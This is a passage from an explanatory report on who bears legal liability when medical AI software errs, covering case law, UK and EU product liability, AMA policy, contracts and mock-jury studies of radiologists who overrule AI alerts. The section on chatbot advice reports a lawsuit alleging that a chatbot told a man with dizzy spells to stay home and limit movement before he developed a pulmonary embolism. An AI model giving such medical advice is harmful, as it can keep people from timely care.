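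The other doctrine is preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval bars most state-law claims about a device's safety, because a jury's verdict would otherwise add to the requirements the FDA had set. A maker that broke those requirements can still face a claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had held that 510(k) clearance generally gives no such protection, because it establishes that a device resembles an earlier one, not that it is safe.

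Makers of software that interprets tests can seldom rely on preemption because most of them use the 510(k) route. Mammogram-marking programs that came to market after the FDA eased their review in 2020 are probably more exposed to lawsuits than older ones.

How these rules apply depends on how the error reached the patient:

| What happened | Whom the patient can sue | What is hardest to prove |
|---|---|---|
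| Software missed a finding and the clinician signed | Clinician, hospital, perhaps the maker | That a competent reader would have seen it |
| Software flagged a finding and the clinician overruled it | Clinician, hospital | That dismissing the flag was careless |
| Software cleared a test nobody read | Maker, hospital or clinic, perhaps the doctor who ordered the test | That a reader would have caught the disease |
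| A configuration fault stopped a correct alert | Whoever set up or ran the system | That the alert would have changed the outcome |

### A miss that a clinician signed

The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A 64-year-old man with a three-month cough has a chest X-ray, and software finds nothing wrong. A radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality, and the family doctor treats the man for reflux. Six months later, scans show a lung cancer that has spread to the bones. A second look at the first X-ray shows an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

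The radiologist and the hospital are the obvious defendants. American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), so the software's miss is not in itself a defence. But missing a cancer isn't always negligent, and experts may well disagree about whether this miss was, as reviewers often do when scoring discrepancies. An expert who already knows where the tumour appeared will also find it easier to see on the first X-ray.

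The Medical Protection Society thinks the maker should share the liability. But one miss does not show that a program is defective, because even a program with 95% sensitivity misses some patients while working exactly as its maker described. The patient would need evidence that the program did worse than the maker had claimed, that it failed on the type of scanner used, or that the maker knew of a weakness and did not disclose it.

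*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that it is hard to establish causation and assign negligence because these programs are opaque. This is an obstacle when a patient needs to know why a program gave one image a low score. A patient who could show that the program missed twice as many cancers as its competitors might not need to know why, but would have trouble getting the data, most of which the maker and the hospitals hold.

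The claim against the clinician is stronger if the clinician had noticed the disease. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a paper on Japanese law, considers a physician who suspects an abnormality but withdraws the finding to agree with the software. Under a 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry, AI is a tool and the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. If the withdrawn finding was recorded, it would also be damaging evidence against the physician.

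### A flag that a clinician overruled

If the software correctly flagged a tumour and the radiologist dismissed it, the maker bears little responsibility. The patient's lawyers may also have a time-stamped record of the warning, which would not exist if the radiologist had missed the tumour without software. Mock jurors tend to blame radiologists more in such cases, according to AJMC.

Dismissing a flag does not in itself prove negligence. Most alarms are false when a disease is rare, so a radiologist who never overruled the software would send many healthy people for unnecessary tests. The patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have taken this flag seriously. A high false discovery rate for the program would help the radiologist's defence, though less so if the system's log shows that the radiologist never opened the result.

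A program with very many false alarms might be badly designed, because users learn to ignore it. A patient could try that argument against the maker, but it would be hard to show that earlier false alarms caused the radiologist to dismiss a correct alert.

### A test that nobody read

The closest American ruling comes from Alabama and involves software that applied fixed rules. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, on Justia, describes a clinic in Albertville that licensed a screening program of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Joshua Sampson went there in August 2015, aged 29, because his father had died of an inherited heart defect.

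The clinic's ultrasonographer measured Sampson's heart, and the clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff typed them into the software. The software labelled the ultrasound result "normal". According to one of the clinic's doctors, HeartWise did not receive the images, and nobody interpreted them while Sampson was alive. A nurse practitioner reviewed the results with Sampson and, his mother testified, gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an abnormal rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

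The patient's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. The licence made HeartWise responsible for the software and data entry, while the clinic kept final authority over patient care, so the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and making referrals. The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program designed for people in their fifties.

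Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer wasn't held liable because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. This leaves out part of the ruling. The court revived a fraud claim over HeartWise's website, which the family said had helped persuade them to choose the program, but did not decide whether the advertising was false. It also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors back to the trial court, because those defendants had never asked for them to be dismissed.

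The ruling protects other companies less than it seems to. The court said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or for having inaccurate protocols in its software, but the widow had alleged neither and had no evidence of either. A patient suing over a classifier would allege that the software was inaccurate. A company whose program is certified to clear mammograms alone could also hardly argue that interpretation was a doctor's job.

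In 1999 the English Court of Appeal upheld findings of negligence in the cases of three women who developed cancer after screeners had reported their cervical smears as negative. The experts had agreed that a screener should report a smear as negative only with "absolute confidence". A court could use this precedent to ask whether software that clears mammograms met a similar standard, although the software relies on a score and a threshold, and no score amounts to absolute confidence.

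Causation would still be difficult to prove. The patient has to show that a reader would *probably* have found her cancer, but in the earlier mammography example, two radiologists would have found exactly half (3 of 6) of the cancers that the software cleared. That figure alone would not be enough, so experts would have to argue over her own mammogram. Her doctor could also be liable for relying on a clear result when she had a lump, since the software is certified only for women without symptoms.

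Automatically released blood test results raise fewer questions about whom to sue, at least in the United States, because the laboratory director is responsible for them.

### An alert that never arrived

In the Philips heart-monitoring fault, the company both ran the service and supplied the application that failed to pass on some dangerous rhythms. A patient could therefore sue it for negligence in running the service, without having to show that software is a product. A claim against the doctor who ordered the monitor would be much weaker, because the report the doctor received looked normal.

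The patient would have to prove that the monitor recorded an event, that the service failed to report it, and that the doctor would have acted in time to prevent the harm. The injury and death reports that the FDA lists do not prove any of these points for an individual patient. A reprocessed recording could prove the first two, but only if the doctor asked Philips for one.

Patients may also run out of time to sue. Many American states allow about two years for an injury claim, and Philips wrote to doctors 29 months after the first events. Many states count the time only from when the patient could reasonably have discovered the error, but some also set a final deadline that applies even if the patient could not have discovered it by then.

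When a hospital connects one company's program to another company's record system, the hospital and the two companies can each blame the others for an error. A patient harmed by a fault like the one at Northwestern, where information reached the record late, might have to sue all three and use their logs to show who was responsible.

### A chatbot's advice

Patients who ask a chatbot about their results may have no clinician to sue. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) describes the allegations. Winters had discussed diagnoses, test results and recurrent dizzy spells with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. He alleges that it told him to limit his movement and stay at home, and said that tenderness in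 his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, and his doctors reportedly thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

Winters is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to Becker's Hospital Review. He wants damages and an order requiring the chatbot to end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. He also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, until outsiders have audited its safety.

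OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, and the product displays a disclaimer saying so. In a failure-to-warn case, OpenAI can't argue that it warned a physician, so it would matter whether it warned Winters himself adequately. The lawsuit claims that the chatbot at first advised him to see a professional and later stopped doing so. Winters would also have to show that, with an adequate warning, he would have sought care in time. The court has yet to test the lawsuit's allegations.

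*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* found only limited precedent for holding organisations that run language models liable for wrong medical advice, partly because many of the models come with disclaimers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He may prove right, but his claim goes further than the medical rulings so far.

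### American states

No federal law divides responsibility between doctors and software makers, so the answer depends on state law. States differ on whether patients can recover partial damages for a lost chance, on limits to damages and on whether software counts as a product. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, says that in most states health care providers are liable when a patient is harmed, whether or not AI was involved. He also says Utah is considering shared liability (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

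State legislatures have done more about oversight than about liability. Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). One California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians using clinical AI keep their independent judgement. A patient might cite a breach of such a law as evidence against a hospital, but the law doesn't settle who pays damages. Some Democrats in the Congress that begins in January 2027 want to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful outputs.

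### The United Kingdom

The Medical Protection Society warns that British clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the legal blame for errors in software they neither designed nor control. Lawton, Morgan and Porter had already used the term in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), a paper the society helped to fund.

The society's main legal point concerns the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products in Great Britain but covers mainly tangible goods. The society says in one place that AI "would not appear to readily qualify" as a product, and in another that the act does not apply to software at all. The first statement is safer, because a court could treat a program built into a laboratory analyser as part of the machine, though a program that a hospital downloads is much harder to bring under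 the act.

Even without strict liability, a patient can sue a developer for negligence, and a hospital that has paid a patient can ask the court to make a negligent developer contribute. Either would have to prove that the developer was careless. Clinicians rarely pay damages themselves. An NHS hospital trust is liable for its staff's negligence, so taxpayers bear the cost, as the society acknowledges. Doctors in private practice need their own cover, which the society sells. The society is right about the gap in the act, but it would also benefit if developers paid more of the claims.

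The society wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products under strict liability. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers wide powers over product safety but does not specify who is liable for harm. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability and planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, is drafting guidance on AI and liability, according to Pulse (2026). NHS England already warns family doctors that their practices "may still be liable" for claims arising from AI transcription software.

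### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a company sells it alone or inside a device. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law, and patients will sue under their own country's version.

According to the Medical Protection Society's summary of the main changes, patients can claim against the original maker, importers and, in some cases, online marketplaces and companies that substantially modify a product. A maker can be liable for an unsafe update or for harm caused by a program's continued learning after sale. The directive also treats someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a European hospital that built its own drafting model, as Northwestern did, could be liable as its manufacturer.

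The reform makes it easier for patients to prove their case. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is at least likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* therefore overstates the change when it says the reform removes the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect. Courts can also order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. That could matter more than the other changes, because the maker holds most of the evidence about its program's errors.

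National negligence law still governs claims against doctors. Doctors do not guarantee that their equipment works, as *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains, so the patient has to show that the doctor was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Suppose a company starts selling a chest X-ray program in January 2027, and it misses a tumour in one patient each in Dublin, Belfast and Birmingham. The Dublin patient can sue the maker without proving carelessness. The Belfast patient probably can too, because EU product liability law still applies in Northern Ireland and the Medical Protection Society expects the new directive to take effect there. The Birmingham patient would probably have to prove that the maker or the radiologist was negligent. If the Dublin hospital had installed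 the program in November 2026, the old rules would apply, at least until the maker changed it substantially.

### What each side wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the group also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Under the policy, a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for harm the product causes. The policy would also protect physicians who decline to use a tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

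Nashville Medical News reports that the AMA had already argued that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. This is the easiest position to defend, since no clinician has a chance to catch the error. Protecting physicians from liability when they review the software's output is more doubtful. Most of these programs are intended for use with a physician's review, so a physician who signed a draft without looking at the image would not have used the software as intended.

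A law that protects physicians who reject AI advice could leave some patients with nobody to sue. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a correct flag, the software has no defect, so its maker is not liable either. Much depends on the law's wording, which could say that rejecting the software's advice is not negligent in itself while still letting patients sue over a careless reading of the image.

Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes a more flexible test in the AMA's nonbinding October guidance. Accountability depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under this test, a maker would be accountable for a weakness it knew about, a hospital for a badly chosen threshold, and a radiologist for ignoring an obvious mass.

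Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their own systems, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The dispute also matters to patients, because monitoring data may be the only proof that a program had started to fail.

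### Contracts and insurance

Hospitals and vendors settle much of this question in contracts that patients never see. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A vendor's standard terms may require the hospital to cover claims arising from the use of the software, and cap what the vendor will pay. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a program and the cap is one year's fees, a $2 million settlement over a defect would leave the hospital paying at least $1.8 million.

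Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework on clinical AI liability targets vendors' indemnity clauses. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's reasoning that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies will probably become better able to protect themselves from liability. Large hospital groups can resist, and Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

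A contract between a hospital and a vendor normally can't take away a patient's right to sue either of them. But in the Alabama case, the court used the licence to decide what HeartWise had undertaken to do, and so what it could be negligent about. The EU directive stops makers from using contracts to limit their liability to the injured person. The Medical Protection Society reads this as also protecting clinicians and hospitals from such terms, but a maker and a hospital can still largely agree between themselves who bears the final cost.

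A right to sue is worth little if the company cannot pay, which is the best argument for the AMA's insurance requirement. Some developers already carry malpractice cover. The company behind the eye-screening program IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the program's diagnoses. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has also bought malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that this may be a sign that more technology companies expect to share liability.

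Other insurers are moving the opposite way. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. These clauses don't apply to malpractice policies, but they could leave a small company that sells report-drafting software without cover for a patient's claim under its ordinary business insurance.

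## Do legal risks push clinicians to agree with the software?

Radiologists decide whether to act on each of the software's alarms, and a patient's lawyers can use a wrongly dismissed alarm against them, though radiologists rarely have a say in their hospital's contract with the software company. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that legal precedents are scarce, so researchers have tested how members of the public respond to invented lawsuits.

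### Two invented lawsuits

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the largest of these radiology experiments in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They recruited "only everyday people" and no radiologists, Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist over a missed abnormality, either a brain bleed that led to permanent brain damage (652 people) or a lung cancer that led to death (682 people).

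The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case, which works out at about 130 people per version. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
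|---|---|---|
| No software was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Software flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Software flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled the software's flag, the share siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. The defence was not clearly better or worse off when the software had made the same mistake as the radiologist.

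In the bleed case, telling participants that the software had a false discovery rate of 50% removed the radiologist's penalty for overruling it. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share by only 6 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is almost never wrong, and that any reminder of its mistakes makes them more forgiving of the radiologist. That explanation fits the 50% figure well. But the 1% figure describes a very reliable program, so participants may have reasoned instead that any bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

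### Reading the scan twice

The same group's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, changed what the radiologist did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse, so they first order a CT scan. The software correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding, and the drug leaves the patient with irreversible brain damage.

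*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compares two versions of a case in which software flagged a bleed on a scan and the radiologist found none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Of the people given the first version, 106 of 142 (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the second. The 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

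Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, attributes this to jurors penalising doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the software. That can't be right, since the radiologist overruled the software in both versions. Participants may have been rewarding the radiologist for the extra effort or for forming an opinion before seeing the flag. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't test whether a second reading helps when the software misses the abnormality too.

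### Blame and control

In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argue more generally that clinicians are blamed because people see the human operator as controlling the technology. As a result, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator", as Bettelheim quotes them. They cite research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than software vendors, hospitals or regulators. They predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault, according to McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025).

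The article presents an argument rather than experimental results, and perceived control can't fully explain how much blame a radiologist gets. The radiologist who read the scan twice got less blame than the one who read it once, though both had the same control over the report.

The law treats relying on the software when it is wrong differently from ignoring it when it is right. Myers and colleagues point out that physicians face both errors, often without any way to tell which one they are making (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025)).

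### The incentive

Suppose that software flags a scan, and the radiologist looks and thinks the flag is probably false:

| | The alarm is right | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist agrees** | Patient gets treatment, and has no reason to sue | Patient has an unnecessary scan and a worrying wait, usually too little harm for a claim |
| **Radiologist disagrees** | Disease goes untreated with a warning on file, and 73% to 79% of mock jurors side with the patient | Patient avoids the scan, and the radiologist gets no credit |

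A radiologist has to decide whether to agree with an alarm without knowing whether it is correct. Agreeing carries little legal risk either way. Disagreeing is legally dangerous if the alarm is correct and has no legal benefit if it is false, so a radiologist thinking only about lawsuits would follow almost every alarm.

Patients bear the burden of doing that. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest X-rays, the software raised 590 alarms, of which 95 were right. Suppose a careful radiologist would dismiss 450 of the alarms and be wrong about 3 of them. Those dismissals would spare 447 people a needless CT scan and leave 3 with a missed disease. Following all 450 alarms would find the 3, with 149 needless scans for each. Whether that is better for patients depends on the disease and on how much an early diagnosis helps, but it is always better for the radiologist because it removes three possible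 lawsuits. Baird makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up while everyone pays for it.

Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the remote-reading company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist can expect at least one malpractice claim for every 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of paid claims against radiologists involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and that payments since 2010 averaged $344,197. The researchers suggest that images drive up payments because experts can re-examine them years later. If the software's result is stored, those experts can examine it too.

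The top right cell is the weakest part of the table. None of the mock jury experiments included a radiologist who followed a false alarm, and the harm from following one isn't always small. If the flag in the stroke case had been false, agreeing with it would have kept t-PA from a patient who needed the drug. That patient could have been left disabled and might well have sued.

The law pushes radiologists to report whatever they suspect or the software marks, which isn't quite the same as agreeing with the software. A radiologist who suspects a nodule that the software didn't mark has no legal reason to keep quiet about it, because a needless scan is still the safer mistake. When the radiologist suspects nothing and the software marks nothing, the software may give the radiologist some legal protection. In the bleed case, 34% of participants sided with the patient when a program with a 1%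 false omission rate had also missed the bleed, compared with 56.3% when there was no software. A radiologist who knew that might search a scan a little less carefully when the software had marked nothing.

### From vignettes to verdicts

Mock jurors read a short written case and answer one question. Jurors in a real trial would also hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and decide whether the mistake caused the harm. Their verdict may not be final. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologist dodges $5M malpractice verdict* (2026), a state limit on malpractice damages shielded a Toledo radiologist from a $5 million jury award over an allegedly missed blood clot.

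The experiments are still relevant even though most claims settle, because both sides consider what a jury would probably do. Brian Sheppard, the law professor on the *Nature Health* paper, says that hospitals can use such results when deciding whether to settle. As a crude illustration, if both sides expected a $1 million award and treated the share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff as the chance of the defendant losing, the value of the bleed claim would rise from $563,000 to $729,000 when the clinician had overruled the software's flag.

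Medical experts might be expected to correct the public's faith in software, especially in countries where they carry more weight than jurors. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions are often decisive. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation with a case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

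The ratings are easiest to read by grouping the versions in which the patient received the same dose:

| Who judged | Standard dose: AI agreed / AI disagreed | Unusual dose: AI agreed / AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 / 5.03 | 5.16 / 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 / 5.79 | 6.07 / 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 / 4.94 | 4.80 / 4.73 |

The same treatment looked more reasonable when the software had recommended it. The German physicians were more lenient than the public overall, but they did not discount the software's opinion. For the unusual dose, its support was worth three quarters of a point to them, nearly twice as much as to the Americans. (Their smaller gap for the standard dose could be chance.)

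An earlier legal analysis in *JAMA* had instead predicted that physicians would be at legal risk whenever they departed from standard care, even on the software's advice, HealthExec reported. In the American ratings, the software's support counted for about as much as giving the standard dose. The differences were modest, though, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The physicians came from four university hospitals and weren't necessarily experienced court experts, and the ratings concerned a chemotherapy dose, not a scan.

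### What clinicians do

A small study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, is the closest test of whether keeping a record of the software's results changes clinicians' behaviour. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. The first session had no software. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from real programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. In one of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted.

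For the eight healthy patients with a false alarm, the five radiologists in the analysis asked for a needless CT in 51.4% of readings without software, 80.5% when the software's result would be deleted and 86.0% when it would be kept. The difference between deleting and keeping the result was statistically significant, but it amounts to about 2 readings out of 40. Most of the increase therefore came from automation bias, and fear of the record added a little. The radiologists could not be sued over an experiment, so the real effect of a permanent record may be larger. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, and cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

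Clinicians also describe legal pressure to agree with the software, as two radiologists in the Munich aneurysm experiment did. But all ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) raised the opposite worry, that relying on software without thinking could be negligent. In a mathematical model from *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians facing moderate liability use the software too little because they fear being blamed for it. When liability is high, they use it too much, because liability has also pushed the developer to make it more accurate.

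Large studies of routine care show little sign that radiologists follow every alarm. According to Woznitza and colleagues, the people who read the X-rays in LungIMPACT said they quickly dismissed most of the software's false positives. German and Swedish radiologists who used software for breast screening did not send more healthy women for further tests. But all three studies were in Europe, and in England the hospital trust pays the damages. Nobody has published a similar comparison from the United States, where radiologists' fear of lawsuits is probably greater.

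American research on defensive medicine, meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves, gives a rough idea of how much legal risk could increase testing. Applied Radiology's *Physicians Practicing in Areas with High Malpractice Claims Order More Advanced Imaging* reports that a 1% rise in paid claims preceded a 0.20% rise in advanced imaging for Medicare patients. If the rise in claims caused the rise in imaging, and overruling the software's alarms led to 10% more paid claims, imaging would rise by 2%.

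Evidence from changes in the law is mixed. Allegretto describes research linking some state malpractice laws to less imaging of emergency patients with headaches (*Malpractice factors tied to imaging use in emergency department*). But when three states passed strong reforms, researchers found no reduction in eight of nine comparisons of scans, charges and hospital admissions (*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*). A study described by Insurance Journal (2013) may explain why. Physicians who worried more about lawsuits ordered more tests, whether or not their state had adopted common reforms. If worry matters more than the actual legal risk, news reports about mock juries could lead to extra scans before any real jury has ruled on a case in which a doctor overruled the software's alarm.

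### Notes, error rates and second readings

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* reports that malpractice insurers want clinicians to write down why they agreed or disagreed with the software. A note such as "unchanged since the 2023 CT" shows that the radiologist looked at the flagged spot and had a reason to dismiss it. None of the mock jury experiments tested such notes, so their value in court is unknown. One of the interviewed physicians worried that documenting the choice could affect liability.

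Notes also take time, and requiring them only for disagreements makes agreeing easier. At 30 seconds each, notes on the 495 false alarms in the chest X-ray example would take about four hours. That is little compared with the time needed to read 10,000 X-rays, but only radiologists who disagree would have to do this extra work. A hospital could avoid this by asking radiologists to choose a reason from a short list whether they agree or disagree. Deleting the software's results would remove the pressure to agree more directly, but the hospital would lose the data it needs to find faults, and patients would lose evidence.

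Disclosing error rates in court has better support, at least for the bleed case. Bettelheim reports that the AMA has called for companies to publish performance data, which would make disclosure easier. The useful figure is the false discovery rate at the hospital concerned, but it won't always help the defence. The experiment used a rate of 50%, whereas 22% of the aneurysm alarms at Northwell were false, and a jury told the lower figure might be harsher. An average rate is also a poor guide to a particular scan if the software gave that scan a very high score. Disclosure would change what radiologists do only if they knew about it when reading scans.

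Reading a scan twice, before and after seeing the software's result, influenced mock jurors more than anything else the radiologist could do alone. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein accepts that this takes longer and says each practice must weigh the extra time against its legal risk. Reading twice could also reduce legal risk without improving care. Clinicians who read first still defer to the software afterwards, and in the experiment the radiologist who read twice missed the same bleed, with the same harm to the patient, as the one who read once. If double reading became common, a radiologist who read only once might look careless.

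vRad's arrangement costs less time. Like the alert that Chekmeyan and colleagues tested, it compares the report with the software's result after sign-off. When the two differ, a second radiologist acts as arbiter and sends the case back, but the first radiologist decides whether to change the report. This leaves a more damaging record if the first radiologist refuses to change a report that turns out to be wrong, because a colleague as well as a program will have questioned it.
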